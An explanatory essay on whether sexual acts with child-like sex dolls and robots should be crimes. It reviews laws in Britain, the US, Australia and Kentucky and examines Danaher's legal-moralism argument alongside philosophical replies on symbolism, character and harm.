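# Should child-like sex robots be a crime? The debate and what it says about how people may treat robots

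## The dolls, the Trottla controversy and the laws

A child-like sex doll is a life-size doll made to resemble a child and intended for sexual use. A child-like sex robot also moves and responds to its surroundings. Several legislatures have banned the dolls or are considering a ban, some by blocking imports and others by punishing owners. The philosophical debate is older than most of these laws. In December 2014 John Danaher, a legal philosopher in Galway, put an article online asking whether sexual acts with such robots, or with robots that simulate refusal, could rightly be crimes even if they harmed no person. The journal *Criminal Law and Philosophy* printed it in 2017.

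In a later article, *Regulating Child Sex Robots*, Danaher (2019) defines a robot as an artificial agent with a body and lists three features that a sex robot will typically have. It has a human form, meaning its makers intend it to represent a human being and people see it that way. It moves and behaves in a human-like way. It also has some artificial intelligence, which may be only a few programmed reactions to what happens around it.

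A device can have each of these three features to a different degree. A doll may have a very human-like form, but it has no movement or intelligence. Adding a recorded voice or a simple response to touch makes it somewhat more like a robot, but there is no clear line between the two. Danaher therefore treats dolls as very primitive robots and discusses the regulation of both together, though he grants that an extremely human-like robot may raise greater concerns than an inanimate doll.

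Philosophers have mostly written about robots, while the police and the courts have mostly dealt with dolls. The legal scholar Bela Bonita Chatterjee, writing after the first British prosecutions, thought it only a matter of time before robotic versions arrived. Dolls are the simpler case because nobody seriously supposes that a doll feels or wants anything, whereas a robot that spoke and flinched might leave some people unsure. Conclusions about dolls may not fully apply to robots, because a simulated response could change what the act means or how it affects the person performing it.

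### Trottla

Danaher's article appeared while people were discussing a proposal by the roboticist Ronald Arkin. In July 2014 he had suggested that child-like robots might be used to treat people attracted to children, much as methadone is used to treat heroin addicts. The article does not mention Trottla, a Japanese company that had been selling child-like dolls for years. Most of the public first heard of Trottla in January 2016, when its founder, Shin Takagi, gave an interview to *The Atlantic*.

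The Independent reported that Takagi had shipped dolls to clients around the world for more than a decade. He said he had set up the company because he was attracted to children and believed they should be protected. According to *Childlike Sex Dolls*, a commentary on the interview by the law firm Sydney Criminal Lawyers, Takagi had never acted on that attraction, and he cited customers' comments as a sign that the dolls had kept children from becoming victims. "I am helping people express their desires, legally and ethically," he told the magazine, a remark also quoted in *On the Doll*, by the fact-checking site Snopes. Snopes had particular reason to cover Takagi's real company because a website that mixes news with satire had earlier published an invented story about dolls for paedophiles, which many readers shared as fact.

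Customers' comments are weak evidence for so large a claim, because customers have an obvious interest in defending what they bought and their comments don't show what they would have done without a doll. In a later interview, quoted in JOE's *Could this bleak addition to the human-size doll industry*, Takagi described many of his customers as good citizens who obey the law and control themselves. If he is right, those customers were not going to offend anyway, which makes it hard to say how many offences the dolls have prevented. Takagi's testimony does not settle whether dolls lower or raise the risk to children, an empirical question on which researchers have since done some work.

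Hundreds of people, many of them parents, told The Independent of their disgust. Some called the buyers "sick", and one reader asked whether committing a crime with a doll might make it easier to go further. Further research could in principle answer that question, but those who called the buyers sick would still think so even if the research supported Takagi.

### What the laws forbid

Legislatures can target the dolls' users, makers or traders. Britain began with the users, mainly because the makers and sellers were abroad. It had no statute about dolls, so prosecutors used section 42 of the Customs Consolidation Act 1876, which bans the import of indecent or obscene articles. The National Crime Agency and Border Force set up Operation Shiraz and seized 123 dolls between March 2016 and July 2017, according to an Australian Institute of Criminology paper, *Exploring the implications of child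 sex dolls* (2020). In *R v Dobson*, a 2017 case that Chatterjee describes, prosecutors at Chester Crown Court secured the conviction of a man who had bought a doll labelled "mannequin" on eBay. The Crown Prosecution Service said it pursued such cases because it saw a link between buying the dolls and other sexual offences against children. But section 42 covers only import, so it does not apply to someone who makes a doll at home or owns one that got past customs. It also does not mention robots.

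On 13 June 2018 the US House of Representatives passed the CREEPER Act (Curbing Realistic Exploitative Electronic Pedophilic Robots), which would have banned the import, distribution and sale of child-like sex dolls and robots. The reason given in the bill was that they lead to rape and tend to normalise sex between adults and minors. Although the title names robots, the body of the bill is mostly about dolls and appears to treat robots as one kind of doll, as Danaher points out. Danaher relates the two the other way round. The Senate did not pass the bill. Two years later, as The Federalist's *House Bill Aims To Ban Child Sex Dolls That Can Promote Pedophilia* (2020) reported, Representative Vern Buchanan introduced the CREEPER Act 2.0, which would have banned possession as well as sale. That bill lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2021.

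Australia got further, with a national bill that was introduced on 24 July 2019 and became law that year. The Australian Parliament's explanatory memorandum lists a bar on "certain dealings with child-like sex dolls" and a separate offence of possessing one. South Australia also drafted a law to cover dolls that federal officers had missed at the border. The South Australian Parliament heard in September 2019 that this bill would punish producing, disseminating or possessing a doll with up to ten years in prison, and would put it "beyond doubt" that the dolls count as child exploitation material. The bill would therefore group the dolls with illegal images, unlike the national law, which has a separate offence for possessing them.

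A Kentucky case shows why the choice matters. Before the state had a law on dolls, prosecutors used its child pornography statute to charge a man who had ordered two. Judge Douglas Grothaus dismissed the charge because no actual child was involved, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported in *Porn charge dropped against Kentucky man who bought sex dolls*. In 2024 the legislature solved this problem by creating separate offences for the dolls. The bill, HB 207, had support from both parties, Ladd (2026) reported in *KY man challenges constitutionality of child sex doll ban. AG pushes back*. The statute bans possessing, trafficking or importing a child sex doll, and permitting or promoting its use. Anyone who has more than one is presumed to intend to traffic them unless the evidence shows otherwise. The statute explicitly covers robots, defining a child sex doll as a "doll, mannequin, or robot"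 that has features resembling a minor's and is intended for use in sexual acts.

Kenneth Moore, a defendant in Union County, brought the first serious challenge to this law. Prosecutors had charged him with trafficking a doll and with offences involving images. His lawyer argued that the definition was too vague, since it does not specify which features distinguish a minor from an adult, and that owning a doll is a form of expression. The petition, which Ladd quotes, also said there was no evidence that possessing one "causes harm to any other person". This last argument had some legal support, because the Kentucky Supreme Court had held in *Wasson* (1992) that the state may not punish private immorality that does not "operate to the detriment of others".

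Russell Coleman, Kentucky's attorney general, replied in April 2026 with a brief, the *Attorney General's Response to the Defendant's Constitutional Challenge*. He argued that a doll is a sexual device and no more a form of speech than a decorated drug pipe. If that is right, the state does not have to meet the standard applied in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), where the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-made images that only appeared to show minors because it found the feared harm to children too remote to justify limiting speech. On privacy, Coleman did not dispute that a ban must be justified by some harm to others, and he insisted that this one "isn't simply about morality". He argued that dolls can help a potential abuser overcome inhibitions and rehearse abuse, that abusers can show them to children to make abuse seem normal, and that their availability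 normalises abuse in general. In response to the complaint that the legislature had made no findings about these harms, he said it did not need to, because a law that affects no fundamental right faces a lenient test and can pass it without scientific studies or data.

The statute survived in October 2026, when a judge in Union County turned down a claim that it was unconstitutional, as Ladd (2026) reported in *Court upholds Kentucky's ban on child sex dolls after constitutional challenge*. The ruling came from a single trial court and does not bind courts elsewhere.

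Britain is moving to close the gap left by the Act of 1876. UK Parliament's *Child-like Sexual Abuse Dolls (Offences) Bill* (2026) is a private member's bill, meaning it was brought by a member of Parliament who is not in the government, in this case the Liberal Democrat Munira Wilson. Such bills seldom pass without the government's help, but this one has it. In *New law to ban depraved child-like sexual abuse dolls* (2026), published on 4 September, the government announced its support for making it a crime to make, buy, sell or own one of the dolls, with up to five years in prison. The bill's long title also provides for seizure and forfeiture, and it mentions dolls but not robots. A Commons committee considered the bill on 21 October, and UK Parliament's record showed it still in the House of Commons in November.

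Danaher's article was about acts, but these laws mostly concern objects and prohibit importing, selling or possessing them. Kentucky's offence of promoting use comes closest to the act itself. A ban on possession is easier to enforce than a ban on use, but it needs its own justification, since owning an object is a step removed from whatever may be wrong with using it.

### A wrong without a victim

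Officials who defend these bans nearly always say they protect real children. They thereby accept, at least for the sake of argument, what philosophers call the harm principle, under which the criminal law may forbid only conduct that harms other people or seriously risks harming them. The principle is usually traced to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Anyone who accepts it must ask for evidence that the dolls cause or seriously risk such harm, and that evidence was thin when most of these laws were written. *Exploring the implications of child sex dolls* lists several possible bad effects and calls them "currently unproven".

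The rival view is legal moralism, which holds that the wrongness of conduct can be a reason to forbid it by law, even where it harms no one else. Many lawyers associate moralism with Patrick Devlin, the English judge who argued in 1959 that the law may enforce a society's shared morality, and with H. L. A. Hart's reply that it should not. Danaher holds a different version, in which conduct is judged by the best available moral theories rather than popular opinion, and its wrongness is a reason for regulation that other reasons can outweigh. One of Danaher's examples is the law against desecrating corpses, which people support because desecration is disrespectful or deeply offensive, even though it need not injure any identifiable person. The old British customs law is somewhat similar, because the test under it is whether an imported article is obscene, not whether it will hurt anyone.

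Part of Danaher's case for moralism is that regulation includes much besides criminal law, such as taxes on cigarettes. Danaher concedes that the harm principle "may have some merit" for criminal prohibitions taken alone. The measures against dolls are criminal prohibitions, with prison terms of up to five years in the British bill and up to ten in South Australia's, so a moralist who defends them has to show that wrongness can justify punishment, not just a tax.

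The moralist must also say what the wrong is, which is unusually hard in the case of the dolls. In ordinary sexual offences the wrong is plain because somebody suffers it. Philosophers call a being that can itself be wronged a moral patient. A child is one, and most people think a dog is too, but a doll is not. Smashing a doll may wrong its owner but not the doll, and the debate assumes the same is true of the robots. If a robot could suffer, the law would have a victim to protect and this difficulty would largely disappear.

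The case attracted philosophers who had no special interest in the devices because it removes the victim, who normally explains why abuse is wrong, yet most people are still sure that something is wrong. They could be mistaken and be feeling only disgust. If they are right, the wrong has to come from somewhere other than the robot. It might come from effects on people, if what someone does with a robot makes real children less safe. On this view, we have an indirect duty, which concerns how we treat the robot but is owed to people. Or the act might be wrong because of what it expresses about children, even if no child is ever affected. Or the fault might lie in the character of a person who wants to do this and enjoys it. None of these explanations is specific to sex or children, and anyone who thinks it wrong to torment a robot that feels nothing will have to rely on one of them.

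## Danaher's argument, premise by premise

If the wrong does not lie in what happens to the robot, it may lie in the person who uses it. Danaher, in *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*, takes this line. The article assumes that the robot is not a moral patient and starts with what Danaher calls a purely robotic act, meaning one that makes nobody more or less likely to harm a person. Real acts may well have such effects, and he considers them later. By "robotic rape" he means sexual acts with a robot that simulates refusal by an unambiguous "no" or by resisting. (Whether "rape" is the right word is itself in dispute, and Robert Sparrow's *Robots, rape and representation* keeps it in inverted commas.) The argument runs as follows:

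1. The criminal law can properly regulate morally wrong conduct even when that conduct harms nobody else (the moralistic premise).
2. Purely robotic acts of rape and child sexual abuse are among the harmless wrongs that the criminal law can properly regulate (the wrongness premise).
3. Therefore the criminal law can properly regulate these acts.

Danaher claims only a prima facie case, which other considerations could outweigh. He writes "regulate" rather than "punish" because he does not assume that criminal law must always aim at punishment. At the end of the article he calls himself "tentative and sceptical". In a blog post about it, *Should we criminalise robotic rape and robotic child sexual abuse?*, he wrote, "I am not advocating criminalisation."

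As worded, the wrongness premise entails the conclusion by itself. The moralistic premise adds only that some harmless wrongs may be criminalised, which leaves open whether these acts are among them. So Danaher needs a test for which harmless wrongs qualify. His moralism does not supply one, because at this stage he holds only that conduct must be wrong before the law may forbid it, which rules out some laws without giving a reason to pass any.

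### The moralistic premise

Danaher borrows two tests from the philosophers Steven Wall and Antony Duff. He defends neither at length and claims only that anyone who accepts either one should also accept his conclusion.

Wall distinguishes four concerns of morality: autonomy, well-being, moral character, and the value of things outside the individual, such as the natural environment. Liberal theories let the law protect autonomy and, to some extent, well-being. Wall wants to add character because he thinks well-being depends on it. In his view, people need self-respect, meaning a belief in the worth of their own life and projects, to live well, and their moral habits are part of that self-respect. So if the law may protect people's well-being, it may also protect their character.

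According to Duff, conduct is a candidate for the criminal law if it is a public wrong, meaning that it is immoral, it calls for a collective response, and its wrongness deserves public attention and condemnation. A public wrong need not harm anyone, and Duff's examples include extreme pornography and hate speech.

A liberal will object that people should be responsible for choosing how to live, and that a state which protects their characters takes over that responsibility. Wall replies that a prohibition may make an option harder to take without removing it, and that losing an option can leave someone freer overall, for instance if they have a compulsion they would rather be rid of. Danaher suggests this may be true of some sex offenders. Wall adds that the law cannot be neutral, because a decision not to legislate also shapes people's moral lives.

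These replies are weak when applied to the dolls. A prison sentence for possession comes about as close as the law can to closing an option, and the point about compulsion applies only to users who wish they did not want the doll. Wall also assumes that the law may protect a competent adult's own well-being, which Mill denied.

Readers who accept the harm principle will reject the moralistic premise, and with it this case for a ban. Danaher has a lot of sympathy with them. When a commenter on the blog post attacked the premise, he agreed that it was the most problematic part of the argument and said that the argument might turn out to be a reductio of expansive moralism, which "wouldn't bother me greatly". These readers can still agree that the acts are wrong, while denying that this alone justifies a ban, and can support one on other grounds if the robots endanger children. In *Child sex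 dolls and robots*, Chatterjee argues from harm for new offences under the Sexual Offences Act 2003, but would exempt fantasy creations that people make themselves and keep solely for private use. Danaher's argument offers no obvious basis for that exemption, since a homemade robot would reveal just as much about its user.

### The wrongness premise

Danaher begins with a case in which most people would accept a conviction. In *R v Shivpuri* (1986), the defendant had a powder he believed was an illegal drug. It was harmless vegetable matter, but he was still guilty of an attempted drugs offence, because English law punishes attempts at crimes that turn out to be impossible. By the same reasoning, someone who mistook a very realistic robot for a real child could be guilty of an attempted sexual offence. A supporter of the harm principle could agree, because a person who tries to abuse a child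 is dangerous. But the owner of a doll normally knows that it is a doll, so we can conclude little about him from this case.

For users who know what they are doing, Danaher turns to work on video games. *The Incorrigible Social Meaning of Video Game Imagery* (Patridge, 2010) responds to players who dismiss criticism with "it's only a game". Patridge starts with a cartoon of Barack Obama eating watermelon. In the United States this is a racist insult whatever the cartoonist intended, because racists there have long used such images to demean black Americans. Elsewhere the drawing might mean nothing. Patridge calls such a meaning incorrigible, by which she means that no one who knows the history and is properly sensitive to it can reasonably deny the meaning. She finds the same kind of meaning in *Custer's Revenge*, a 1982 game in which the player's reward is a simulated rape of a Native American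 woman.

Someone who enjoys that game may be racist or sexist, or may not know the history. Patridge is most interested in the player who is neither racist nor sexist, knows the history and still sees no reason not to enjoy it. She argues that this player lacks sensitivity to what the image means and sympathy with the people it targets, and that this is a fault of character even if nobody suffers from it.

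Danaher argues that a person who enjoys a purely robotic act either wants to do the real thing or is disturbingly insensitive to what the act means. Either way, the act is supposed to meet Wall's test because it shows a defect of character. If the person is insensitive, the act is supposed to meet Duff's test as well, because insensitivity is a failure to respond properly to a wrong that society has long tolerated.

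Danaher's step to Wall has a gap. Wall would let the law prevent harm to character, whereas Patridge is concerned with what enjoyment reveals about character. She says that if a friend enjoys virtual sex with children, our main worry is that the friend is already worse than we thought, not that the enjoyment will make the friend worse. Danaher moves from one idea to the other with little argument. He writes that the acts "involve harm to moral character" when he has shown at most that they are evidence of bad character. If the bad character came first, forbidding the acts may only remove a sign of it.

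The step to Duff's idea of a public wrong has a different problem, at least for child-like robots. Patridge mostly derives incorrigible meanings from histories of oppression, and she doubts that the meaning of sexualised images of children depends on any such history. She says that enjoying the thought of sex with young children exposes a flaw in just about anyone. This makes the judgement on the user firmer, but bases it on the user's desire rather than on the insensitivity to a shared history that made the wrong public. Danaher says in the blog post that the public-wrong argument applies particularly to robots that simulate refusal, but legislatures have mostly been banning child-like dolls.

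The commenter who attacked the moralistic premise also doubted that desire and insensitivity are the only possibilities. Someone might prefer robots to people, know that a robot's behaviour is only software, and enjoy it for that reason. Danaher accepted that such a person would need a different analysis, but replied that someone attracted to machines as machines would not need them to look like children, which seems right. Another reader asked why a person alone with a device should be a criminal when consenting adults may legally act out the same fantasies with each other. This question is harder, and Danaher left it unanswered. Consent explains why role-play does not wrong the partner, but a purely robotic act does not wrong a partner either. If enjoying the pretence reveals a bad character, it would seem to do so in both cases.

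### From games to robots

Danaher thinks the argument is stronger for robots than for games, because a player acts through a character on a screen and the user of a robot acts in person. The philosopher Geert Gooskens had argued that acts in a game cannot be right or wrong. He drew on Edmund Husserl's account of images. When I look at a photograph of my grandfather, I see a grey shape on a piece of card, and it is only as if I saw him. Husserl thought the same was true of feelings, so a picture of suffering arouses only as-if pity. Gooskens concluded that a player who commits a crime in a game only as-if intends it.

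Danaher rejects this even for games, since someone who cries at a painting of a starving child is really crying. In a later chapter, *The Law and Ethics of Virtual Sexual Assault* (2018), he adds that people readily extend their sense of their body to artificial objects, as in a well-known experiment where they come to feel that a rubber hand is theirs. He says that with a robot there is no image in between. Gooskens could answer that the robot is artificial too, but in Danaher's view the user would still be insensitive to what the act means.

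Physical contact is a poor test of sincerity, though, since actors on a stage touch real people while only pretending. One of Gooskens's examples, which Danaher discusses, suggests that real arousal is a better test. An actor gives a convincing performance as a rapist and later tells a friend that he was really aroused during the scene. The friend will be uneasy, because the pretence has partly broken down. Gooskens thought this justified discomfort but not blame. Sexual arousal is the whole purpose of a sex robot, so its user is in the actor's position every time. But so is anyone who is aroused by a game, so the example gives no reason to judge robots more harshly. *On the Morality of Enjoying Simulated Rape with Robots* (Young, 2025) argues similarly that, as far as the motive for enjoyment goes, robots are morally no different from other media.

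In the 2018 chapter, Danaher calls it "probably a mistake" to criminalise assaults on virtual characters that no human controls, even when the user wears immersive equipment. He thinks the user does something wrong, but that prosecution is no better a remedy than sending drug addicts to prison. In his earlier article, he treated fully immersive virtual reality as equivalent to the robotic case. If the two are equivalent, his later conclusion should apply to robots too.

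Sebastian Ostritsch has since offered players a different defence. According to Young's (2017) *Objections to Ostritsch's argument*, Ostritsch holds that playing a violent game is not intrinsically immoral, but that the game as a whole can deserve condemnation. Danaher's article came out earlier and does not address this defence, though Patridge's insensitive player would be an obvious counterexample. Applied to robots, Ostritsch's view would support a ban on making them more than a ban on using them.

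Danaher cites a 2012 experiment to show that acts with physical objects engage our moral faculties more deeply. For *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues recruited 108 people and told them everything would be pretend. One group performed five acts of mock violence, such as hitting an assistant's protected shin with a hammer, firing a replica gun in his face and smacking a realistic baby doll against a table. Another group watched someone else do this, and the rest made similar but harmless movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail. The researchers measured the resistance of participants' blood vessels, which rises under stress. Before the action, it had risen by an average of 75 units in those about to perform the violence, 34 in the onlookers and 29 in those making harmless movements. Afterwards, the figures were 47, 10 and −28.

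Danaher reports that people found the acts "very difficult" to perform. He infers that anyone who performs and enjoys robotic rape or child abuse must either have defective moral intuitions or have worked to overcome sound ones.

The experiment gives this little support. It measured stress, not reluctance, and Cushman and colleagues report only one participant who refused, and that person declined every action. Reactions also varied widely (the standard deviation was 73 around that average of 75), so some ordinary people probably reacted very little. A weak reaction is not a sign of bad character either. Participants who reacted less were more willing, in hypothetical dilemmas, to harm one person in order to save several, which a utilitarian would count in their favour. The acts were also violent, not sexual, and nobody was doing them for pleasure. Cushman and colleagues suggest that people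 learn an aversion to movements they associate with a victim's distress. A robot that simulated refusal might trigger that aversion where a silent doll would not. But stage actors overcome the aversion as part of their job, so overcoming it does not by itself show bad character. There may well be something wrong with a person who enjoys such acts, but the experiment does not show it.

### Violence and ordinary sex robots

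If an act with a robot can be a crime because of what it reveals about the user, the same might be true of "killing" robots for fun. Morgan Luck raised this problem for video games in 2009, and philosophers call it the Gamer's Dilemma. Many people accept virtual murder but not virtual child abuse. Luck examined the usual reasons for treating them differently and found that each applies equally to virtual murder. Ali (2015), in *A new solution to the gamer's dilemma*, describes the dilemma as forcing players to either accept virtual paedophilia or give up many existing games.

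Danaher admits his argument may imply that it is appropriate to criminalise destroying robots for recreation, but he does not want to commit himself to that. He uses Patridge's test to separate the cases. Violence in games is usually aimed at aliens or spies and has no fixed connection with real oppression, whereas sexual violence has one. On this test, a simulated lynching would be as bad as a simulated rape, which seems right.

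The answer is less secure for child-like robots, because the verdict on them rests on the user's desire, and Luck pointed out that a player may enjoy virtual murder because real murder attracts him. Danaher could reply that few players of shooting games want to kill anyone, while, as Patridge says, it is very hard to imagine someone enjoying virtual paedophilia without some attraction to children. But that only makes the desire less common among players, and a player who does want to kill would be as guilty as the owner of a doll. *Resisting the Gamer's Dilemma* (2022) suggests that the remaining difference in our intuitions may have a non-moral basis, which would not help a legal moralist.

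The argument might also condemn all sex robots, on the ground that their users reduce a sexual partner to an object. Danaher answers that a robot is an object, so using it as one is not obviously wrong, and that objectification is not always wrong even between people, who may consent to it. He is concerned with whether a particular use has a bad meaning of its own, such as condoning rape. Patridge's account is broader. She thinks that the routine sexualisation of women in video games also gets its meaning from real oppression, and an ordinary sex robot in female form looks like a clear case of the same thing. Anyone who relies on her account has to accept that such robots are suspect too, or explain why the criminal law should cover only the worst cases.

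### What could defeat the case for a ban

Danaher then drops the assumption that the acts affect nobody else. If the robots make users significantly more likely to commit real offences, the case for a ban becomes stronger and even a follower of Mill can accept it. If they make users significantly less likely to offend, the case fails. The acts would still be wrong, but real abuse is so much worse that preventing it matters more, and Danaher points out that people already advocate far more drastic treatments, such as chemical castration. If there is no significant effect, or the evidence is unclear, the original argument stands. He thought this was the most likely outcome, based on the mixed research on pornography.

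Danaher suggests that unclear evidence might even favour a ban, drawing on the legal philosopher Leslie Green. Green argues that the law may try to improve a society's moral attitudes, and that attitudes to sex need improving, since even women who have never been raped change how they live for fear of it. Laws other than rape law could help ensure that men recognise refusals. Danaher proposes that a ban on robots that simulate refusal could be one such law, perhaps along with a rule that a sex robot must clearly signal consent before anyone can use it. He says that even without strong evidence of an effect on real rape, we should not risk making the problem worse.

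This treats two different situations as one. If good studies found no effect, there would be little risk left to guard against, except perhaps a vaguer one to people's attitudes. If good studies are lacking, the robots may be causing offences, but they may also be preventing some, so a ban is a risk as well and caution alone does not favour either side. Besides, Green is writing about men who disregard women's refusals, which has little to do with child-like robots, and Danaher applies the point specifically to robotic rape.

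Enforcement could also do harm, above all to privacy, because people would mostly use the robots at home. Danaher replies that privacy is already badly compromised, that we may be coming to care less about it, and that the police could monitor a robot connected to the internet. This reply is weak because surveillance can be harmful even when it is easy, and a doll has no connection to monitor. His better suggestion is to go after manufacturers and suppliers, as many countries do with illegal drugs, although he notes that people might assemble robots from innocent parts or print them at home. But the wrongness premise is about the character of someone who enjoys the act, and a manufacturer may care only about the money, so the manufacturer's offence would have to be helping others to do wrong.

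Danaher thinks prison would be "heavy-handed, and probably disproportionate" for both users and manufacturers, though he allows that the volume of use or evidence of harm could change this. He suggests fines, or compulsory therapy or education for users. If he is right, his argument does not justify the prison terms in the British and South Australian bills, and legislators who want such sentences will need evidence that the dolls endanger children.

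## Symbolic harm and virtue: what the act expresses and what it shows about the user

Critics of child-like sex robots often conflate two claims, and Danaher's argument uses both. One is that a sexual act with such a robot expresses something disrespectful about real children. The other is that it shows a bad character in the user, or helps to form one. Either can be true without the other. A foreigner who repeats a racial slur without understanding it says something insulting but shows no malice, while someone who hates a neighbour and hides it perfectly has a fault of character but expresses nothing. The difference also matters for the law, because makers and sellers are as open to criticism as buyers if the problem is what the robot expresses, whereas a fault of character belongs only to the person who has it.

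### What an act with a robot represents

In *Robots, rape and representation*, Sparrow gives the most careful account of the first claim. He writes about robots modelled on women, so his conclusions need some adjustment to apply to child-like ones. He says that sex with a robot is strictly speaking masturbation, because the robot feels nothing, but that it also represents something, much as a performance does. When a man ignores the protests of a woman-shaped robot, his act represents the rape of a woman.

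The man might reply that he is attracted to robots as robots, not as substitutes for women. Sparrow accepts that such people exist, but he thinks an act, like a word, gets its meaning from a community and not from the person who performs it. To find that meaning, we can ask what most people would conclude if they learned of the act, or what a well-informed representative of the community would conclude. Sparrow thinks that as long as robot fetishists are a small minority, both methods lead to the conclusion that the act represents sex with a woman.

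The two methods may give different answers about a robot that neither consents nor refuses. A well-informed judge might reason that sex without consent is rape, so the act represents rape. Sparrow suspects that most people in Australia, North America and the UK would not see it that way. Child-like robots do not raise this problem because a child cannot consent. A sexual act with a robot that represents a child therefore represents abuse, whatever the robot's makers have programmed it to say. It may still be unclear whether a particular device represents a child, which was part of Kenneth Moore's complaint about the Kentucky statute.

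Representing a wrong is not always wrong, since novelists do it all the time. Sparrow compares the robots to advertising and argues that even if the act does not lead to more rapes, it "exhorts and endorses" rape. He has some sympathy with those who answer that fantasy should be free from moral scrutiny, though he points out that we condemn racist representations. He concludes that if enjoying such representations has no effect on behaviour, the claim that it is wrong must rely on virtue ethics, the tradition that judges conduct by the character behind it. So for users, Sparrow's claim about what the act expresses depends on his claim about what it shows about their character.

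Sparrow thinks that designing and building a robot for this purpose expresses much more contempt than using one, even if nobody ever uses the robot, because the work is deliberate and takes a team, money and a long time. This gives legislators a more direct reason to act against manufacturers than Danaher's argument did.

### Disrespect and consensual role-play

Tillson (2018), in *Is it distinctively wrong to simulate doing wrong?*, defends the symbolic claim without relying on a theory of character. Tillson distinguishes simulating a wrong, as a player does by making a game character commit murder, from consuming a representation of one, as the reader of a crime novel does. On this view, consuming a representation is not disrespectful in itself, but simulating a wrong is. That makes the simulation pro tanto wrong, meaning that the disrespect counts against it but other considerations can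 outweigh it.

This deals with the case of the novelist's readers, and it also fits robots, whose users do more than watch. But it applies equally to shooting a guard in a video game, so it does not solve the Gamer's Dilemma.

Mulert (2026) largely accepts Tillson's view, and thinks the act disrespects the people whose suffering it represents. But she thinks the context can cancel that disrespect. She starts from a comparison that one of Danaher's readers made and Danaher didn't answer. In 2025 the developers of *No Mercy*, a game that simulated rape, defended it by pointing out that consenting couples act out similar scenes at home.

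Mulert answers that role-play and the use of a robot can simulate the same content but differ in structure. Partners who role-play properly agree beforehand on limits and on a safe word that stops the scene at once. Throughout the scene, they respect each other's sexual autonomy, the value that the simulated act violates. According to Mulert, this context makes the scene an expression of respect. A robot's user has nobody to respect, so the act still expresses disrespect. Programming the robot to negotiate first would not help, because that would only simulate respect.

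To test whether a context cancels the wrong, Mulert asks which wrong the scene simulates and whether the context affirms the value which that wrong violates. Suppose a couple re-enact an attack on a real woman whose case was in the news. Their consent to each other does not address the wrong done to her, and Mulert thinks the scene is still wrong.

The same test is harder to apply to child-like robots. If two adults role-play and one pretends to be a child, their consent affirms the autonomy of adults. But the wrong they simulate is done to someone too young to consent, and their consent does not obviously affirm anything about such a person. Mulert leaves open a similar case, in which two men role-play and one pretends to be a woman. She says the answer depends on whether we think the simulated wrong violates women's autonomy or human autonomy in general. Her argument therefore explains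 why a robot that simulates refusal might be worse than role-play between adults, but it gives less reason to think that a child-like robot is worse than role-play in which an adult pretends to be a child.

Her argument also depends on the claim that a person alone can express real disrespect but not real respect. On her view, burning a gay pride flag in an empty room insults people, while raising one there may show solidarity but does not give them respect in the same way. This is doubtful, because people light candles for the dead when nobody is watching, and most of us would call that respect.

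### Danaher's symbolic-consequences argument

Danaher himself came to think that symbolism settles less than he had suggested. Danaher (2017), in *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate*, finds a common pattern in several objections to sex robots in general, including those of Kathleen Richardson, who campaigns against them:

1. Sex robots do or will symbolically represent ethically problematic sexual norms.
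2. If they do, then developing or using them will have negative consequences.
3. Therefore developing or using them will have negative consequences, and we should probably do something about it.

Danaher points out that the last part of the conclusion does not follow from the premises. He accepts the first premise for at least some robots, but thinks their symbolism can change in two ways. Designers can remove it, for example by building a robot that sometimes refuses and always signals when it is willing. A society can also come to read the same object differently. Danaher repeats Herodotus's story of the Greeks, who burned their dead out of respect, and the Callatians, who ate theirs for the same reason and thought burning them was treating them like rubbish. The Fore people of Papua New Guinea also ate their dead and caught a fatal brain disease from it, which gave them a strong moral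 reason to change what counted as respect. Danaher argues that if a practice has good or bad enough effects, we may have to revise its meaning, and "the consequences of the symbolism becomes all important".

The example of the dead fits child-like robots badly. Burning the dead and eating them are both conventional ways of showing respect, so a society can swap one for the other. A child-like doll represents a child mainly because it looks like one, and what its use represents is wrong under any convention. Danaher says that in some distant culture sex with a robot might signal "safety and respect", and he accepts that attitudes to representations of children could change too. For those attitudes to change, people would have to see the doll as a sign that its owner was keeping away from children.

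Danaher's 2017 claim that the symbolism is not "incorrigible" need not contradict his 2014 argument, because even a meaning that is incorrigible in Patridge's sense could change as a society's history goes on. The two papers do conflict over what to do when the evidence is unclear. His 2014 case for a ban held even if the evidence was unclear, whereas in 2017 he says the consequences will decide the matter. Because nobody knows those consequences, he proposes introducing sex robots gradually, as a social experiment that society monitors and can stop.

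He makes an exception for robots that cater to rape fantasies or to sexual interest in children, which he says "could be outlawed or banned". He mentions that these robots might also have good effects, but does not explain why a ban on them should not have to wait for evidence too. By 2019 he was again arguing for restrictions on child-like robots, this time based on the user's character and on caution about the unknown effects. His practical conclusion about them has changed little, but he no longer bases it on symbolism alone.

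### What the act shows about the user

Virtue ethicists count a person's thoughts and desires as part of their character, whether or not the person acts on them. Sparrow can therefore say that someone who regularly enjoys simulated rape is cruel and sexist even if he never harms a woman. The same reasoning applies, at least at first sight, to someone who enjoys simulated sex with a child.

Danaher summarises a different argument by Litska Strikwerda, which starts from Alasdair MacIntyre's theory that virtues are connected with the goods internal to an activity. She holds that sex at its best is mutual, embodied and consensual, and that sex lacking one of these features is incomplete. In her view, masturbation is incomplete but tolerable, because it does not endorse ignoring anyone's consent. Computer-generated child pornography is not tolerable, even though no child took part in making it,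 because the person aroused by it endorses sex that disregards consent. Since sex between an adult and a child is always imposed, Strikwerda argues, an act with a child-like robot is a replica of imposed sex and "likely to erode respect for persons". She adds that people tend to treat robots as if they were human, so a user's attitude to the robot probably resembles his attitude to children.

MacIntyre's theory contributes less to this argument than it seems to. Strikwerda allows masturbation, which is also incomplete, so incompleteness cannot be what makes using the robots wrong. It must be wrong either because it endorses imposed sex, which is the symbolic claim again, or because it erodes the user's respect for people, which is a prediction about its effect on him. If evidence disproved that prediction, Strikwerda could still say that the act shows a lack of respect, but not that it makes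 the user worse.

Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Sterri object that for some users the act may even show good character. People do not choose to be attracted to children. If someone with that attraction keeps away from children and uses a substitute that feels nothing, they say, he shows "respect, care, and concern" for children. Danaher gives three answers:

- The objection covers few people. Perhaps 5% of the population are paedophiles, and many who abuse children or fantasise about it are not.
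- Whether the choice shows good character depends largely on its consequences. If using a robot encourages someone to seek out real children, it does not show good character, even if the robot itself harms nobody.
- An act can be less bad than another without being good. Beating someone up is better than killing them, but both show bad character.

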